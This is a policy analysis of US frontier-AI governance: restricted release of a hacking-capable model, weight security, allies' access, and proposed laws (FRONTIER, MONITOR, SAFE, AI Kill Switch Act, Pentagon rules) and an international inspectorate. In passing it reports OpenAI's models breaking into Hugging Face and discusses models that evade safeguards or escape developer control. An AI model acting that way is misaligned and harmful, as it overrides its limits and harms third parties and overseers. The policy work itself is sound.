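No public document explains what qualifies an organisation as a trusted partner under Executive Order 14409, so an excluded organisation has little basis for challenging the decision.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, after consulting the heads of the NSA and CISA. Under such criteria, a small company that makes the control software for 400 waterworks, for example, could qualify because of what would happen if the software failed, even if officials had never heard of the company. If they rejected it, the company could at least cite the published criteria and ask why.

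Access should depend on more than an organization's function. A water utility where everyone shares one password shouldn't have a powerful hacking model, even though it provides an essential service. The United States also has about 50,000 community water systems, far too many for a restricted release, so officials would have to rank applicants, perhaps by the number of people who depend on them. Anthropic considered both how far the effects of an attack could spread and the applicant's own security when it chose participants for Glasswing, which suggests how this could work.

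Asking applicants for evidence, as Anthropic does, would address any concern among officials that published criteria are easier to cheat. Applicants could not then qualify just by repeating the criteria's wording. Anthropic's public instructions list the certificates, test reports and registry entries that a security firm can submit. Anthropic has therefore told the public more about who can use its hacking tools than the government has about its trusted partners.

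### Does the delay last long enough?

The main argument for restricting access to a model is that defenders can fix their software before attackers get a model that is as capable. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

Moonshot took five, with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Counted from the April announcement, Anthropic's selected defenders had a lead of about seven months.

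The lead was shorter for easier attacks. In July, Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, took over the practice network that Mythos Preview had first beaten in April. Woodward and Rogoyski note that it succeeded only once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models, but its weights were due to be released by the end of July. Kimi K3 still could not turn known browser flaws into full attacks, so defenders kept more of their lead in that area.

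Seven months is a long time for a company that controls its own code, such as Mozilla, but not for volunteers. Suppose that Anthropic sent all of its 530 reports on open-source software in the 45 days between 7 April and 22 May. Reporting all 3,900 estimated flaws at that pace would take:

3,900 ÷ 530 × 45 days ≈ 331 days, or about 11 months

That is four months longer than the lead, and it excludes the time needed to write and install the repairs, so restricting access could not give open-source projects time to fix everything. However, the pace may well have improved after May, and a sensible team would start with the flaws that put the most people at risk. Many of the reports were also less than seven weeks old, and maintainers usually get 90 days.

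Companies used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. They had staff to review the patches, which many open-source projects lack. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups at the launch and in August announced another $35 million in credits for using its models. The credits are useful, but they don't pay volunteers to review patches. A restricted release would do more good if it came with funding for repairs.

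The delay was probably still worthwhile. Most users lost little, because they could still buy other good models, and it protected some of the most widely used software in the world. The case for keeping a model from defenders weakens as open-weight models catch up, because attackers can then use those instead.

### Keeping the parameters safe

A thief who copies a model's parameters immediately gains the company's entire technical lead, so the company has to protect the parameters from hackers and from its own staff.

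A large model is a little harder to steal because it takes longer to copy. A closed model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. If the company limited outgoing data from the computers that hold it to 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need over three days to copy it, and someone might notice. Companies can also encrypt the files, let very few people copy them, and record everyone who tries. A patient spy could still send the data out in small pieces or bribe an employee.

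The America First Policy Institute worries most about models known only to the companies that built them. If a foreign government stole one, its hackers could have a better model than the Americans defending against them. NSPM-11 tells agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect their technology, which leaves unwilling companies to set their own standard. This is a weak arrangement for something so valuable. The June controls were much stricter about foreign employees querying Fable 5, even though querying it would not have given them the model's parameters.

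### Allies and small operators

Businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 without warning in June and had no remedy under their contracts, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards only weeks earlier. European leaders met President Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit soon afterwards but did not discuss the order, according to RUSI.

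Few allies can build a replacement. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier models, and the cost of training the best ones grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access, run models on their own computers, share costs with neighbours, and keep open-weight models in reserve. They concede that the danger lies mostly in the future, because most successful attacks still exploit basic mistakes.

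The open-weight reserve is the quickest of these options to arrange, though Washington may like it least. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model, but the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and a health service that adopts one has to worry about hidden faults and whether Beijing will allow the next release. RUSI points out that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on a Chinese model. Every sudden American cut-off makes that choice look more reasonable, so it is in the United States' own interest to promise its allies notice before a cut-off and a way to appeal it.

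By June Glasswing had about 200 members, although Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. A small operator such as a rural hospital benefits when software makers repair their products, but nobody has checked the hospital's own network settings. The wider access tiers in October helped, because a small security team can now apply and expect an answer in two days. A hospital with no security team still needs security staff more than a better model.

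### Access as reward or punishment

A government that decides who gets a valuable model can favour its friends. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that some AI developers have given money to Trump or to projects linked to him while lobbying for exemptions, and that they can appeal to him directly. The Commerce Department's order came three months after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. People asked whether that dispute had influenced the order, and the administration's allies denied it.

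No public evidence proves that it did. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general. But OpenAI got a conversation and a limited launch, while Anthropic got an order on a Friday evening. That may be because Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not.

Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". RUSI argues that without a shared standard, each developer bargains with the government alone, and one that has just been punished is in no position to refuse. Their customers face similar pressure, since a bank that hopes to become a trusted partner may hesitate to criticise the officials who help choose those partners.

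Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is fair and based on technical facts. In June the department did not publish its evidence or the standard Anthropic had to meet, so even an official who acted in good faith would have had trouble proving that good faith.

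## Which laws and institutions have been proposed, and what would each change?

Three bills in Congress would give the Commerce Department an explicit power to block a dangerous AI model, so it would no longer have to improvise with export controls as it did in June. All three would regulate the companies that build models but would hardly affect how soldiers and intelligence officers use them. Separate proposals on military use may be more likely to pass, because members can attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than sixty years.

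*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three bills on 4 December. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Members can reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, but President Trump could veto them. In September, he dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

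### Whom the three bills would cover

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the three proposals, in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, but it is the only one of the three that now has backers in both parties: Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and Republican Celeste Maloy.

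The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows in detail how such a law might work, though the revision may have changed parts of it. It covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the European Union's threshold. Duties then grow with the size of the company:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model when it releases one, and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
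- A "large" developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. It is large if, over three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI.
- A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire an independent verification organisation to assess it continuously.

The test requires both revenue and spending, so a company that spent $20 billion on a model for its own use and sold nothing would not count as large. Safe Superintelligence might avoid the audit this way.

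The post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out another flaw in the bill, which would let officials raise the computing threshold but never lower it. The bill directs them to consider improvements in algorithms when they review the threshold, but such improvements are a reason to lower it, because they let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing.

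MONITOR would apply when a company wants to release an advanced model. SAFE would apply earlier, before a company uses a new model internally, so it would cover the unreleased models that Executive Order 14409 may miss.

### Who would do the testing

FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private verification organisations, while SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called independent monitors within the companies one of the most promising suggestions.

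A verification organisation hired by the company it examines has a reason to be lenient. The July version of FRONTIER tries to correct for this by having the government license these organisations, check their independence from the industry, and revoke the licence of any whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected. An organisation could keep its licence if it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice, which would give assessors a good reason to document problems.

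It would apply a much weaker standard, under which protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $200 billion in benefits but has a 1 per cent chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. At 3 per cent, the expected loss is $300 billion, and it fails. No existing test can distinguish a 1 per cent chance of disaster from a 3 per cent chance, so the verdict would depend mostly on the assessor's assumptions.

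Using government evaluators avoids the problem of who pays, but the government would have to recruit them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewing a similar blueprint, concludes that compulsory evaluation is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. It also argues that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. That seems right if Congress funds it. CAISI's present staff of about 30 would provide only six people per laboratory, even if all of them worked on evaluations.

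### Stopping a model

The bills differ most in what happens if the government does nothing. Under FRONTIER the company can release its model, whereas under MONITOR it has to wait for approval. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Their description fits what officials asked of OpenAI in June.

FRONTIER would give the commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy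 of every order.

This procedure is much fairer than the one Anthropic faced in June. The July text also makes these orders the only way a federal official can restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But the Commerce Department's June letter relied on other grounds, which a future secretary could cite again to avoid the hearing.

SAFE, the most far-reaching proposal, would require models to meet federal safety standards and let the secretary block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep people involved in AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI development. That is a lot of discretion for a small agency, particularly as there is no agreed way to measure how fast capabilities are growing.

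The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. In an emergency, the Homeland Security Department could order them to use it, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Developers lose this ability once they publish a model's weights, so a strict reading of the bill would prevent them from publishing the weights of these models. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee that handles most such bills, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*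 (2026).

### Liability, state laws and starting dates

FRONTIER would punish most violations with fines of up to $1 million a day, and breaches of an emergency order with fines of up to $10 million a day. Victims would not receive the money. SAFE would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Such a law would probably have given Hugging Face a clearer claim for its costs after OpenAI's models broke into it in July. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability the hardest part of such schemes to define, because it requires turning a principle of responsibility into a standard that courts can apply.

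The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. It targeted laws in California, New York and Illinois. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* noted the opposition to this restriction and criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. By December, none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws.

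Under FRONTIER's July text, officials would have 180 days to write the main rules, and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. Under SAFE, the secretary could halt models in an emergency almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues gives no starting date or liability rule for MONITOR.

Eighteen months is a long time in this field, where models took only about eight months to progress from AISI's small practice network to Zero Energy, its hardest. But a regulator that started work with no staff would probably approve everything or delay everything.

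### Would the bills reach the government's own use?

The proposed laws would mostly leave the gaps in governing national security use open. The July text of FRONTIER excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The Pentagon's suppliers would still have to publish frameworks and report incidents, but nobody would have to assess the danger of the Pentagon's lawful use of their models.

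The bill would probably not have applied to the military strike on the school at Minab, even if it did not exclude government activity. The strike killed far more than the 50 people that the bill's definition requires, but the definition covers only models that help to make certain weapons, escape control, or commit an attack without meaningful human oversight. The military says humans approved its strikes.

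MONITOR and SAFE also focus on developers. The Pentagon could learn something useful about a model from tests done before its release, but neither bill would set rules for how commanders use it.

### Proposals for the Pentagon

In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes it as a way to use the Pentagon's buying power before Congress agrees on wider rules. Companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights, how they protect those weights, and when a model has evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. They would have to report thefts and similar incidents within 72 hours, and serious flaws within seven days of recognising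 them as serious. Every 90 days, they would also have to certify that their information was still accurate.

The bill would fill an information gap by requiring a supplier to tell the Pentagon if a new model behaved strangely in testing, since the Pentagon might be about to use that model in a war. But it would not require the Pentagon to tell anyone, including the supplier, how it used the model or how often the model was wrong.

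The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would put the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" rule and its weapon reviews into law, so a defence secretary could no longer weaken them alone. It would require ways for people to supervise and stop a system, and records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The bill would prohibit AI from making the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but AI could still help choose nuclear targets. A separate bill by Senator Gillibrand would forbid that too.

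The provision for recording targeting data may be the most useful of these. With such a record, the Pentagon could have answered the questions about AI's part in its strikes in Iraq. The provisions' effect depends largely on whether the final definitions include software such as Maven. The committee also assigned a testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

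The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and its text addresses domestic surveillance less than rival Democratic bills do. One of those bills, Schiff's HALO Act, covers AI in "autonomous and semi-autonomous lethal strikes" and domestic mass surveillance, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026). The term "semi-autonomous" could cover software that only recommends targets.

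Congress had not finished the defence bill by 3 December, when the Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were still considering adding chip export controls. The bill's AI provisions could still change, since negotiators from the two chambers often drop provisions that one committee has approved.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI joined the pledge and paused training of its most capable models, according to Lau and colleagues. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law for frontier laboratories. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and it would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes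 a general pause.

SAFE is the bill closest to this plan. It provides for the evaluators and the power to block, and CAISI could presumably impose the wait through its control over the pace of development.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture". This is when companies shape the rules that govern them in their own favor, usually by raising costs for smaller rivals. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic already has a large safety staff, which a start-up would have to hire, and a company that helps design the tests learns early how to pass them.

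However, details of both proposals count against the charge of self-interest. FRONTIER's heaviest duties apply only to companies that earn billions, and Amodei's waiting period would most disadvantage the company with the strongest model, which could well be Anthropic. Even a self-interested proposal could prevent more harm than it causes, and Congress can change it, for example by exempting small companies or keeping developers off the bodies that write the tests.

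### Delay, China and the security agencies

Delay also harms people, including defenders who would use a better model to repair their software. Suppose five companies each submit four models a year and one team of reviewers spends 30 days on each. The team would finish 12 of the 20 models that year and leave eight waiting. Congress could pay for a second team, or let a model go on sale if reviewers miss a deadline. A deadline would protect companies from a slow agency, but it would also reward a company for submitting a complicated model when reviewers have little time, such as in late December. An emergency power such as FRONTIER's would cause less delay because it would never be used on most models, but it helps only if someone notices the danger in time.

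Whether a rule would help China catch up depends on whether it delays development or only release. Amodei's proposed 90-day wait would stop a company from working on its next model, but a review before release would not. About five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, matched it at hacking. If each wait delayed American companies by a full three months and Chinese developers kept their pace, two waits would eliminate a five-month lead.

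That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Companies could do other work during the wait, and Chinese developers might move more slowly with fewer American advances to learn from. Supporters can also point out that a lead is worth little if a spy copies the weights or the leading model escapes its developer's control. Still, nobody has shown how much safer 90 days would make the next model. A pacing law should therefore include a plan for what evaluators would do in that time and a date by which Congress would have to renew it.

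The third objection is that compulsory review would give security agencies too much power. The three main bills partly address this by assigning the review to Commerce, a civilian department. But Commerce imposed the June controls, and its secretary serves the same president as the director of national intelligence, who leads the White House's AI task force. A hostile administration could use a licence to punish a company that had criticised it, much as Judge Lin found the Pentagon had tried to punish Anthropic.

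Supporters reply that the executive already holds much of this power without the safeguards. The NSA designates models under a classified threshold, and Commerce acted by letter. This is a good argument for FRONTIER's written findings, expiry dates and hearings, but a weaker one for MONITOR. Under MONITOR, an official who wanted to hurt a company could simply leave its application unanswered, and a court would find it harder to review a delay than an order.

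### Could inspectors check AI as they check uranium?

A law in one country cannot bind developers elsewhere, so some people want an international inspectorate. In May 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI projects. It would be able to inspect systems, restrict their use and require audits. The nuclear agency's inspectors weigh nuclear material, seal containers, film storage rooms and compare the totals with a state's declarations. A bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, so inspectors know roughly how much missing material should worry them.

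The closest thing to plutonium in AI is the advanced chip. Chips are scarce, few companies make them, and large collections of them use a great deal of electricity. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. With 100,000 of them, a developer could reach FRONTIER's threshold in about a month. They would draw roughly 140 megawatts, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding them. A patient government could use 10,000:

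10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

Those chips would need only about 14 megawatts, so it would be easy to pass off the facility housing them as an ordinary data centre. Newer chips are even easier to hide.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, so that a developer could later prove how it had trained the model. This might work for declared data centres whose owners cooperate, but it would reveal nothing about undeclared ones. Inspectors could also test any model a government handed over, but they would not know whether it was the government's best.

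The comparison with nuclear material stops holding once training ends, because a model, unlike plutonium, can be copied. A thief can put a copy on a few disks and leave the original where it was, and no inspectorate could account for every copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AI then looks more like biology, where small facilities and ordinary equipment make cheating hard to detect. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining it.

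Military use would be even harder to inspect. The United States, Russia and China accept few nuclear inspections themselves, and none of them is likely to let foreigners examine its targeting software. Compliance with the rules on autonomous weapons that experts are drafting at the United Nations would also be hard to check. Two drones with the same hardware may differ only in a software setting that makes one wait for an operator's approval, and someone can change that setting after the inspector leaves.

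An agreement limited to what inspectors can check would still have some value. Governments could declare their largest data centres, warn each other when a model escaped or attacked another country's networks, and agree on how to test for dangerous abilities. Nuclear inspection also began with gaps, and Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991. That failure led governments to give the International Atomic Energy Agency stronger powers.

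### What each proposal would fill

A dash means that a proposal adds little or nothing clear.

| Proposal | Rule | Information | Authority | Accountability | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July details) | Publish and follow a safety framework | Audits and incident reports | Temporary emergency orders | Fines; hearings and court review | Lawful government use; big spenders with little revenue |
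| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent verification | Refusing a release | – | Government use; perhaps models kept inside a company |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal safety standards; limits on pace | Government evaluators inside companies | Blocking a model; emergency halts | Liability to third parties | Government use; most dangers in the first 18 months |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut a model down | – | Homeland Security orders | – | Weights already published; government use |
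| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Reporting duties for large AI contractors | Security incidents and worrying behaviour | – | Certification every 90 days | How the Pentagon uses the models; public reporting |
| Senate defence bill provisions | Human judgement and testing in law; no AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Targeting records; incident repository | Ways to stop a system; a testing office | Human responsibility in law | Acceptable error rates; most surveillance; agencies outside the Pentagon |
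| HALO Act | Limits on AI in strikes and domestic mass surveillance | – | – | A clear chain of command | Civilian developers; agencies outside the Pentagon |
| Amodei's plan | Risk assessments; a wait between generations | Outside testing; evaluators inside companies | Blocking risky training | – | Government use; developers abroad |
| International inspectorate | Agreed limits on training | Counts of chips; checks on declared training | Inspection where states consent | Diplomatic pressure | Secret projects; copied weights; military use |
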